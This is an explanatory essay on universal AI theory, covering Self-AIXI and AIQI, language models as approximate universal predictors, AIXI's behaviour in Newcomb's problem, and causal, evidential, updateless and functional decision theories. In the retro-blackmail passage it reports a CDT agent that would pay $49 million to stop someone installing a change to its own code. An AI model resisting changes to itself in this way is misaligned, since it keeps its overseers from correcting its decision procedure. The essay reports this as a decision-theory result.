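Self-AIXI can do worse than AIXI. Suppose each round of a game has two turns, and the agent knows the rules. Going left first earns 0.6 whatever the agent does next. Going right first earns 1 if it goes right again and 0 otherwise. AIXI goes right twice. Suppose Self-AIXI's mixture contains two equally likely policies that both go left first, but after going right, one would go right again and the other would go left. Self-AIXI then values going right first at 0.5, so it goes left. Going left never reveals which of the two policies is correct, so it goes left forever, even though it would have gone right on the second turn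 if it had gone right on the first.

Catt and colleagues' main theorem excludes such cases by assumption. It has three conditions:

- The true environment is in the agent's class of environments.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is in its class of policies.
- The policy is "sensible off-policy", meaning roughly that the reward still missing after the worst one-step departure from its usual behaviour is not much greater than the reward missing along its usual path.

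Under these conditions, the expected difference between AIXI's value and Self-AIXI's, as calculated with ξ, shrinks to zero along the histories that Self-AIXI produces. Extending this result to value in the true environment also requires that ξ come to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the third condition fails only in exotic cases, but it fails in the game above, which is not very exotic.

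In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (February 2026), Yegon Kim and Juho Lee remove that condition by making the agent take a random action with a small probability τ. In the game, it would occasionally go right by chance and then choose right again. After a few such rounds, ζ would favour the correct policy, and the agent would switch to going right. Kim and Lee prove that this version eventually comes within ε of the best possible value, where ε depends on τ.

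The condition on Self-AIXI's own policy, a grain of truth condition, still has to be met. This is hard because the policy depends on the mixture that must contain it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) supplies a suitable class using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device.

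Catt and colleagues also tested the idea by changing MC-AIXI-CTW to use predictions of its own actions, instead of random actions, when sampling futures. After 10,000 turns, the new version averaged a reward of 1.08 per turn in the cheese maze, against −1.0 for the original, and 0.24 on the grid, against 0. It also did better at Tiger, and the two versions did not differ significantly in the other two games. They ran each game only once, and the agent still used tree search, so the results show that self-prediction can help a planner, but not that it can replace one.

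### AIQI

Self-AIXI still needs a model of the world to calculate Q, but Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, does not have one. It predicts only its return, the discounted reward over the next H turns, from the history and the action it is considering. This makes it "model-free", like Q-learning, and it is the first such agent proved to behave near-optimally in general environments.

AIQI rounds returns down to a multiple of 1/M and keeps a Bayesian mixture of rules for predicting them. It takes the action with the highest predicted average return, except that with probability τ it acts at random. Because the return from an action is not known until H turns have passed, AIQI uses N separate predictors, with N at least H, and each one learns only from every Nth turn.

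The main theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must contain the rule that correctly predicts AIQI's own returns. If this condition holds and the settings are suitable, then with probability 1 the value of AIQI's policy eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's settings are τ of at most 0.0001, M of at least 10,000, H = 917 and N of at least 1,307. Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI eventually comes within ε of AIXI's value under the mixture ξ.

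As with Thompson sampling, the theorem does not penalise falling into a trap, and an agent that keeps acting at random will eventually fall into any trap that stays within reach. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI partly for this reason, citing a proof that agents that become optimal in the strong sense are also certain to die.

Another player's record can also mislead AIQI. If it learns the two-turn game from someone who goes right first but then goes right again only half the time, it will value going right at 0.5 and prefer left. AIXI would learn the rules from the same record and calculate that going right twice earns 1. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI fails in this way in a similar game, even when the record is unlimited. Giving up the world model is therefore a disadvantage for an agent that has to learn from others.

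In three small games, a version of AIQI that uses CTW earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time, because it does no search. But it played 100,000 turns while MC-AIXI-CTW played 10,000, and its settings were far from those in the theorem. On the grid, for example, H and N were both 12. Self-AIXI and AIQI also don't solve the problem of computability, because they move the work from planning to prediction, and prediction over all computable hypotheses is uncomputable too.

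### From log-loss to universal prediction

Some researchers see large language models as a step towards AIXI because these models are predictors. Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. The training minimises log-loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a predicted probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and a standard coding method can store it in about 3 bits. The total loss is therefore close to the size of the text after compression with the model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

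Training of this kind can also produce a Bayesian learner. Suppose a developer trains a network on many sequences from the guessing game, each made with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or biased. A predictor that updates its probability of heads by Bayes' rule after every flip achieves the lowest possible average loss. A network that reaches this minimum has learned to update on evidence within a sequence, even though its weights don't change after training. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network has learned how to learn.

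Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, replaced the coins with random programs on a universal machine. The ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff's. To generate the data, they had to limit the programs' length, running time and output, but the data's distribution approaches Solomonoff's prior as the limits rise. They also prove that the predictor stays universal when the sampling favors interesting programs. In their programming language, such sampling produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

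In experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, larger networks did better, and Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, applied what they had learned from random programs to other tasks. On data from random context trees, the largest networks matched context tree weighting (CTW), the optimal predictor for such data. The proof that training on random programs converges to Solomonoff's predictor is less informative because it assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

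*From AGI to ASI*, a later 2026 paper led by Genewein, extends the argument to compression in general. It describes pretraining on the internet as a resource-limited version of universal compression that improves with scale. Combined with the results on Self-AIXI and AIQI, this suggests that a good enough predictor could perform most of the functions of a general agent, with some explicit planning added.

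### Where the argument is weak

Real training only gets close to the minimum loss. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a small excess loss η adds only a similarly small prediction error on average, when environments are weighted by their prior. In a single environment with prior weight w, however, the added error can be as large as about η/w.

The proof uses sequences with a rare beginning. Suppose a sequence opens with a stretch that has a probability of one in a million under the ideal mixture, and a flawed predictor treats the next 10,000 bits as coin flips. Because the opening is so rare, this adds at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits to the average loss, which is too little to notice in training. But on that sequence, the predictor makes 10,000 useless predictions, even if the rule behind the sequence is simple enough for a Solomonoff predictor to learn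 after about 20 mistakes.

This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show that any actual model behaves this way. But it does mean that a model can have a low average loss and still perform very badly on unusual problems. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models with high benchmark scores fail on rare tasks. They also prove that the error stays small if no environment is much more common in use than it was in training, so adding synthetic examples of important but rare tasks should help.

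A more basic problem is that the internet is not a sample of the output of random programs. A model trained on it learns a mixture weighted by how often people write things, whereas Solomonoff's mixture is weighted by how short the programs are. In effect, the training data set the model's prior, as the choice of reference machine does in Solomonoff's theory. This probably makes the system more useful, since its prior favors the actual world, but it also means that theorems about universal priors do not automatically apply.

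*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison, as its title indicates. The digits of π illustrate the difference. Each digit comes up about a tenth of the time, so a compressor that relies on frequencies saves nothing, whereas a Solomonoff predictor finds the short program that generates them all. A language model may not find such a program in a single pass, but present systems can also write and run code. The software that Zeng and colleagues built for ARC-AGI-3 uses this ability to model each game, which makes it closer to AIXI than next-token prediction alone, although it considers only a handful of programs while AIXI weighs all of them.

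Present systems therefore seem to approximate a Bayesian mixture over their training data reasonably well, but Solomonoff's mixture only loosely. Their resemblance to AIXI as an agent is even less certain. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far training with rewards, or the software around a model, supplies the planning that AIXI does explicitly. They list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of current models. They also describe their own theoretical arguments as incomplete and inconclusive.

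### What the theory helped to build

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) proposed AIXI as the gold standard for practical AI programs to aim at, but few developers seem to have done so. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, write that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and that a significant gap between theory and practice remains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for building an engine.

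Some successful AI methods came before the theoretical work that relates them to AIXI. Language models were learning from examples in their prompts in 2020, four years before Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on random programs. DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero trained a network to predict the moves that their own search would choose. Catt and colleagues describe this practice as successful but motivated only by heuristics, and they offer Self-AIXI as a theoretical explanation of why it works. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, also co-wrote the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, but both systems use a kind of tree search that Go programs had used before either of them.

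The systems derived directly from the theory are small: MC-AIXI-CTW and its relatives, and the networks trained on random programs. The theory also suggests adding data from random programs to a language model's ordinary training text, which developers could test on a much larger scale. Grau-Moya and colleagues' results suggest this could help, and Li and Teng's theorem gives a reason to expect better performance on tasks underrepresented in ordinary text. If such data clearly improved a leading model, that would be stronger evidence for the theory than its explanations of methods that already worked.

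## Would AIXI take one box or two in Newcomb's problem?

Whether AIXI takes one box or two depends on how the game is presented to it. AIXI is defined only in terms of actions and percepts, so it can learn about the predictor only from what it observes.

AIXI has the same form as CDT. A CDT agent assigns the same probability to the box being full whether it takes one box or two, and AIXI likewise gives each environment the same weight whichever action it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore calls AIXI's mixture "explicitly causal".

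This does not settle the choice, because each environment takes the action as an input and may use it in any way to produce the next percept. In some programs, called "fixed" here, the opaque box already has definite contents when AIXI acts. In others, called "linked", the box pays a million if the input is "one box" and nothing if the input is "both boxes". AIXI's framework allows linked programs, even though they look like backward causation, because it requires only that an action not affect earlier percepts. The agent sees what was in the box only after it has chosen.

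Let w be the share of weight on linked programs, and let f be the probability of a full box according to the fixed ones. With the usual payoffs and a perfect predictor, the expected rewards are

- One box: w · 1,000,000 + (1 − w) · f · 1,000,000
- Both boxes: w · 1,000 + (1 − w) · (f · 1,000,000 + 1,000)

AIXI takes one box when 999,000w > 1,000(1 − w), where w is the probability it gives to programs in which the contents depend on its choice. This holds whenever w is above 1/1,000, so AIXI takes one box even if it is 99.8% sure that its choice makes no difference to the contents. Suppose two programs fit everything seen so far, one that links the contents to the choice and one that fixes them regardless. AIXI still takes one box if the linked program is up to nine bits longer, since 2⁻⁹ is about 1/500. At ten bits, w falls just below 1/1,000 and AIXI narrowly prefers both boxes.

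### A repeated game

Suppose AIXI has played 20 rounds, choosing one box or both in no obvious pattern, and the million has been there exactly when it took one box. A program that links the contents to AIXI's choice covers all 20 rounds with one short rule. A program that fixes the contents independently of the choice has to list them separately, at about one bit per round, which gives it roughly a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. AIXI therefore takes one box, unless the linking rule is very complicated.

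If AIXI has always taken both boxes and found the opaque one empty, the program "always empty" fits its record as well as the linked program does. AIXI may still experiment by taking one box. This costs 1,000 if the box is always empty, but if the linked program is right and 1,000 rounds remain, AIXI gains 999,000 in each of them. The experiment is worthwhile if the odds in favour of the linked program are better than about one in a million, so that program can be up to 19 bits longer than its rival and still justify the experiment.

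Some people would deny that this is Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) holds that the agent must have ample time to think after the predictor irrevocably sets up the boxes, because earlier deliberation might causally influence the prediction. In a repeated game, each choice can influence later predictions, so even an ordinary CDT agent may take one box to build a reputation.

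The two agents choose differently in the last round. A CDT agent that knows the box has already been filled takes both, since there are no later rounds in which a reputation for taking one would help it. AIXI still takes one, because the linked programs still have nearly all the weight. It calculates as a CDT agent would, but from a model in which the choice determines the contents. This model misdescribes the physics but predicts the payoff correctly.

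If AIXI can see into the box before choosing, it perceives the contents before it acts. No program can make an earlier percept depend on a later action, so AIXI takes both boxes, however many rounds it has played. A good predictor will foresee this and leave the box empty.

### A single game described in advance

The harder case is a single game that someone explains to AIXI beforehand. AIXI would first need enough experience of language and people to know that such explanations can be true. In a long dispute on an internet forum, the participants assumed it had this experience and still disagreed about what it would do.

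Those who expected AIXI to take both boxes relied on its preference for simple programs. An experienced AIXI would mostly believe in programs that resemble ordinary physics, in which a box filled an hour ago has definite contents now. AIXI calculates the reward for both actions within the same program, so the contents are the same either way and taking both boxes always yields 1,000 more. A program that linked the contents to AIXI's choice would need an extra mechanism to add or remove money at the moment of choice.

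Their opponents replied that if AIXI had good enough evidence that the predictor was reliable, then by definition it would give most of its weight to programs in which the contents match the choice. They argued that such programs need not involve anything supernatural, because in a deterministic universe the initial state leads to the choice, and a predictor could have read the choice off that state. An environment program receives AIXI's action as an input, so it can treat the action as one more fact about the initial state, visible to the predictor but not to AIXI. The other side thought it far-fetched that the predictor could see such a fact when nothing AIXI had observed showed any trace of it.

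One participant imagined AIXI watching the predictor play against 1,000 other agents while AIXI's own two boxes stood untouched in full view. The predictor is right every time. A program that lists the forecasts and the choices separately could need 1,000 bits more than one in which both have a common cause, such as the way each agent is built. AIXI will therefore believe in a common cause for the other agents. It cannot extend this explanation to itself, because its programs treat its own actions as inputs that nothing causes. Its list of programs does not include the true account, in which AIXI's own design explains both the forecast and the choice, so it has to choose between a fixed program and a linked one.

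Watching other agents does not help much with that choice. A fixed and a linked program that agree about everything else predict the same percepts until AIXI acts, so nothing AIXI sees beforehand can change their relative weights. One of those who expected one-boxing guessed that describing the link would take fewer than 100 bits, and that a camera could supply that much evidence in a fraction of a second. But the evidence would have to come from forecasts of AIXI's own actions, and even a 50-bit penalty reduces a program's weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

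AIXI therefore seems more likely to take both boxes on a first encounter. This isn't certain, because the threshold is only nine or ten bits, and changing the reference machine can easily shift program lengths by more than that. If the predictor has already forecast many of AIXI's other actions correctly, a general rule linking forecasts to inputs may be the simplest explanation, and AIXI would then take one box the first time it was offered the choice.

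Part of the dispute came from a misreading. One participant at first assumed that AIXI's programs print out the agent's actions along with its percepts. That describes a different agent, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* calls joint AIXI. Its weights depend on the action it is considering:

w(ν | h, a) is proportional to w(ν) · ν(h, a)

Here ν(h, a) is the probability that ν gives to the history h followed by the action a. When the agent evaluates an action, programs that gave that action a high probability gain weight. If most of the surviving programs model a world with a reliable predictor, those that give one-boxing a high probability also model the opaque box as full, and joint AIXI takes one box for the same reason an EDT agent does.

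### A predictor that reads the code

In the third version, the predictor examines AIXI's code. No program can calculate AIXI's actions in every situation, so no computable environment can contain a predictor that does. A predictor can still be right about a single game, where there are only two possible answers, and it may be able to reason about AIXI without running it. If it can show that fixed programs have more than 99.9% of AIXI's weight, it can conclude that AIXI will take both boxes, so the predictor will leave the opaque box empty. AIXI can follow the same reasoning and will expect the opaque box to be empty, take both boxes, and collect 1,000.

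A predictor can run the code of computable approximations to AIXI, such as AIXItl. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) uses the possibility of such a simulation to defend one-boxing in general. It argues that to predict someone reliably, a predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person. Someone facing the boxes therefore cannot rule out being the simulation, whose choice causes the real box to be full or empty.

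Even a CDT agent has a reason to take one box if it might be the predictor's simulation. One-boxing adds $1,000,000 to the real agent's winnings if the agent is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it is not, so one-boxing is better whenever the agent's probability of being the simulation is above 1/1,001. This argument requires the agent to care about what the real agent receives. AIXI and its approximations count only the reward in their own history, so a simulated agent of this kind would gain nothing from a million dollars paid to the real agent after the simulation had stopped.

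Strictly speaking, a predictor that runs the agent's code falls outside AIXI's framework, because the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's whole policy and not only on its past actions. AIXI's percepts may not reveal this dependence. If AIXI always takes both boxes, a program in which the opaque box is always empty predicts every percept correctly, even though the box would have been full for an agent with a different policy.

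### One causal extension and two evidential ones

An agent that plans ahead can also treat its actions as evidence, as joint AIXI does. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out the ways to do this. Its agent has a model μ of a world with a hidden state s that influences both the agent's actions and its percepts. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box. The model must give every action a positive probability, since an agent cannot condition on an action it considers impossible.

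The agent has a fixed lifetime and a policy π. Let V(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h and following π from then on, and let u(e) be the utility of a percept e. The three theories give

Causal: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, π) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

Each sum is over the possible next percepts e, and V(hae) is the value of continuing with π after receiving e. In each theory, the agent adopts a policy that it will still prefer to follow at every later step.

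The formulas differ in what the agent treats as evidence about the hidden state s. In the causal formula, do(a) is an intervention that sets the action from outside and cuts its connection to s, so the agent keeps the belief μ(s | h) it had before considering a. An action-evidential agent uses μ(s | h, a). A policy-evidential agent also conditions on what it will do on later turns, which Everitt and colleagues sum up as "the kind of agent I am".

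They also considered a version of CDT that intervenes on the whole policy at once, and proved it equivalent to the ordinary version. Intervening on a later action gives no evidence about s and cannot affect an earlier percept, so it doesn't change the probability of the next percept. CDT therefore has only one natural extension.

In one of their examples, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. The box starts with an even chance of being full, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The table gives the value of four policies.

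| Policy | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |

The two evidential theories lead to different values for looking in the box before choosing. An action-evidential agent doesn't treat looking as evidence about the contents, so it expects a 50% chance of finding the box full. By the time it chooses, it already knows what is in the box, so its choice provides no further evidence. It therefore values looking and then taking one box at 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000. A policy-evidential agent treats its later choice as evidence from the start. If it plans to look and then take one box, it is 99% sure that the box is full, so it values the plan at 990,000.

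The policy-evidential agent cannot carry out this plan, though, because like any EDT agent it would take both boxes once it had seen the contents. Both evidential agents end up taking one box without looking. A causal agent takes both boxes and is indifferent to looking.

Another example offers the agent a contract that costs 300,000 and fines it 2,000 if it later takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its forecast. The contract will make it take one box, which the predictor will foresee, so signing is worth 700,000, compared with 501,000 for refusing and taking both. The evidential agents refuse because they expect 990,000 without a contract.

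### The parasite and the doctor

The evidential theories lead to different actions in an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent is infected with probability 0.5. A doctor can remove the parasite, but treatment lowers utility by 4, while illness lowers it by 10. Without treatment, an infected agent falls ill at once with probability 0.8, and otherwise meets a kitten first. A healthy agent always meets one. Petting the kitten adds 1 to utility, and in the model infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2.

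Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten, because doing so would be bad news about its health. For an action-evidential agent that skips the doctor, the chance of falling ill at once is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it meets the kitten and leaves it alone, the chance that it is infected is only 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −4.3

which is worse than the fee, so the agent pays. A policy-evidential agent already counts its future restraint as evidence of good health. Its chance of falling ill at once drops to 10/31, skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5, and it stays at home.

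This result depends on an arbitrary detail of the model. The agent must act on every turn, so one that has already fallen ill makes a second, pointless choice, taking each of two options with probability 1/2. Conditioning on the full policy therefore halves the weight of those histories, although the second choice is unrelated to kittens. If the agent had only one option at that point, its chance of falling ill at once would be about 0.49, and it would go to the doctor after all. The intended reasoning seems to be that an agent disposed to leave kittens alone is probably healthy. If the agent conditions directly on this disposition, its chance of being infected falls to 0.2, and skipping the doctor is worth −2.

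Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility an agent gets by following it. The causal agent does worse in the Newcomb examples, and the evidential agents do worse in the kitten example, where they give up a pleasure that has no effect on whether they are infected. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

In Everitt and colleagues' formulas, if the hidden state is the environment program, AIXI's weights correspond to μ(s | h) and joint AIXI's to μ(s | h, a), so AIXI is causal and joint AIXI is action-evidential. But they also show that the causal agent's choice depends on what the modeller includes in the hidden state. If there is only one possible hidden state and the contents of the box are a random result that follows the action, as in a linked program, the causal and action-evidential values are equal and both agents take one box.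 The forum dispute was in effect about which of these models AIXI would learn, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for choosing between them.

### When the predictor knows the agent's doubts

A predictor can exploit the probabilities that an agent assigns to its own actions. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) divides the agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that decides, and the first is never quite certain what the second will do. The agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected reward conditional on that act, as EDT prescribes.

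Hoang works out how much the predictor has to know for one-boxing to be the better choice. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor starts from the same prior as the agent but has more data. It calculates a probability ω that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with probability ω. The agent does not know ω. Let p be the agent's own probability that it will take one box, and let σ² be the variance of ω as the agent sees it. Then

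P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)), so one-boxing is better when this difference exceeds the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

The agent's choice depends on how much better the predictor knows the agent than the agent knows itself. With the usual prizes and p = 0.5, σ needs to be only about 0.016 for the agent to prefer one box, so it is enough for the predictor's estimates to typically differ from the agent's by two percentage points. If the predictor knows no more than the agent does, σ is 0 and the agent prefers both boxes.

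Another of Hoang's theorems concerns a more hostile predictor. The agent may open one of n boxes. The predictor knows the agent's data and prior, so it can work out the probability the agent assigns to choosing each box. It puts a reward of 1 in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n and leaves the others empty. Such a box always exists, because n probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be above 1/n.

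The agent knows all this, so it can work out where the reward is. But it gives a probability of at most 1/n to opening that box, so by its own estimate it will choose badly with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten boxes. With two boxes and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the reward is in the second box and the agent is 70% sure that it will open the first. If it resolved to open the second and came to believe that it would, the reward would have been in the first.

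The theorem shows only that the agent must expect to open the wrong box, not that it will. Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee always choosing the act with the highest conditional expected reward, and that a designer can at best aim for one that often does.

AIXI escapes the theorem because its framework leaves out this kind of environment. Hoang states the assumption as an equation:

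E[R | X and P(X) = p] = E[R | X and P(X) = q]

R is the reward, X is an action, and p and q are any two probabilities that the agent might have given to X beforehand. Once the agent has acted, the probability it had given to that action makes no difference to its reward. This holds for a chess program whose opponent sees only its moves, but not when another system can inspect the agent and respond to what it finds. Anyone with a copy of the agent's software could do this.

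## What do functional and updateless decision theory add, and can they be programmed?

If other people can read an agent's code, the agent needs a way to deal with their predictions. Its designers may not be able to leave this to the agent, even if it can rewrite itself whenever its way of making decisions is costing it money. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) found that an agent that starts with CDT would replace it, but with something that still fails in a predictable way.

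### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Suppose someone is about to copy a CDT agent and make the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent can rewrite its code before the copying, any change will end up in both players. Rewriting itself to cooperate is therefore worth 2 and keeping CDT is worth 1, so it rewrites itself. If it can rewrite its code only after the copying, a change affects just one player, so it keeps CDT and defects, as does its copy.

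Predictions work the same way. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. One predictor copied its code on Monday, another will copy it on Wednesday, and both will offer it Newcomb's boxes on Friday. The rewrite can influence only the second prediction, so the new program takes one box from the second predictor and probably wins a million. It takes both boxes from the first and probably wins 1,000. In general, a CDT agent's successor takes account of copies and predictions based on its code at or after the rewrite, and ignores those based on anything older.

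An attacker can exploit this gap. In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher has the agent's original source code and can release a computer virus. The virus would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million, so the researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent has time to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. A CDT agent doesn't, because the researcher's forecast is based on the old code, and the agent assumes that nothing it does now can affect what that code would do. If the agent is certain it will be blackmailed either way, it concludes that refusing would turn a $100 million loss into a $150 million loss. It would pay $49 million to stop somebody from installing the change.

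An agent that saw itself and the old code as one decision procedure would make the change, and the researcher would foresee this and leave the agent alone. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers cannot rely on self-improvement to produce a good decision theory. The most promising candidate they discuss is updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single action and treats its choice as determining what every copy of its procedure does.

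### Choosing a policy before looking

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDT on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this work first appeared. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines a program that can read its own source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the calculation as a formula. For every possible policy f, the program works out

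EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The sum is over possible world histories E. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the program follows policy f, and U(E) is the utility of E. Once the program has found the best policy, it looks up that policy's output for its actual input X. The theory is called "updateless" because X never changes the probabilities M.

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, from a 2009 post by Nesov, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears of the game when the coin has already landed tails. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

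- Pay after tails: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950
- Refuse after tails: 0

After tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot cause anything good. An EDT agent also refuses. It knows the coin landed tails, so paying is no longer evidence that it will get the prize. A UDT agent still gives heads a probability of one half when it evaluates its policy, so it pays. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them before the toss.

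An agent that expects many such offers clearly does better by paying. But Nesov rules out both repeated offers and parallel worlds in which the coin lands heads. An agent that pays then knows that nobody will ever benefit, so it is much less obvious that paying is rational.

The same reasoning makes more sense when the aim is to keep a secret. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But Bob understands how Alice thinks, so if she always shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs her 25 cents, so a UDT agent hides even a low card.

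Choosing a whole policy can also help copies of an agent coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each wins a prize if one chooses A and the other chooses B. A copy that considers only the output for its own number has no reason to prefer either letter. If both copies search through whole policies in the same order, they will settle on the same one, such as "A for 1 and B for 2", and win.

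### Choosing the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT) puts more emphasis on the copies and predictors. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, which other systems may also compute. Two calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor and the agent arrive at the same answer about what the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor and the agent both "subjunctively depend" on the function.

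FDT differs from CDT in where the agent intervenes on its model of the world:

CDT: arg max E[V | do(act = a), x]

FDT: arg max E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is utility, x is what the agent has observed, and P is its probability distribution. G is a graph of dependencies, which for FDT are logical as well as causal. A CDT agent imagines changing its physical act and whatever the act causes. An FDT agent imagines its decision function giving a different output for the input x, so every copy and every prediction that depends on that output changes too. The FDT agent also doesn't condition on x, so it still considers worlds in which it would have observed something else.

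This matters if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees the million. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, since 1,001,000 is more than 1,000,000. An FDT agent asks what its function should output for the input "full". If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, the values are

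- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An FDT agent therefore takes one box, even though it can see the million. The box will nearly always be full for FDT agents and empty for CDT and EDT agents.

FDT agents usually refuse to pay blackmailers, but this depends on the sums at stake and how often the blackmailer mispredicts them. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000, and threatens only agents that it expects to pay. If the probability that it wrongly expects payment from an agent that would refuse is 0.0009, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average. A policy of paying costs $1,000 every time, so the agent refuses even after receiving the threat. If the probability of error were 0.0011, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay.

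The table adds two cases. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue someone from the desert only if that person is going to pay $1,000 on reaching the city.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
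| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Hitchhiker, once in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Blackmail by a good predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |

FDT agrees with CDT about smoking because the lesion neither computes nor predicts the agent's decision. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, consider FDT structurally very close to CDT. In both theories, the agent holds fixed whatever it cannot influence, but an FDT agent counts anything that depends on its decision procedure as something it can influence.

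Yudkowsky and Soares also use a case in which CDT is unstable. Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will go there, and his predictions are perfect. Survival is worth 1,000,000 and moving to the other city costs 1,000. An FDT agent stays where it is, because Death will find it either way. A CDT agent treats Death's destination as fixed, so it prefers to leave whenever it expects to stay, and to stay whenever it expects to leave. However it resolves this, it acts as if it had at least an even chance of survival. It therefore won't pay a dollar for a truly random coin, which would give it a real even chance. This seems a worse mistake than taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the agent knows that it will die without the coin.

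In practice, FDT and UDT are nearly the same. An agent using the FDT formula above chooses one output at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. They think this makes a difference only in problems with several agents, such as the game with the two letters.

### If the procedure had given another answer

To use either theory, an agent has to work out what would happen if its procedure returned X when it actually returns Y. A program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing that the procedure returns X is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 3159. AIXI avoids this difficulty because its environments take the action as an input.

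In FDT, the graph G is supposed to provide the answer, but nobody knows how to construct it. Causal graphs are also hard to draw for an agent made of transistors, but Judea Pearl has at least developed a theory of how to infer causes from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a similar theory for logical dependence perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. According to Soares and Fallenstein, such a theory would have to cover cases such as an opponent that runs the agent's algorithm in another programming language, one that copies the agent's action 80% of the time, or one that relies on a rough mental model of the agent.

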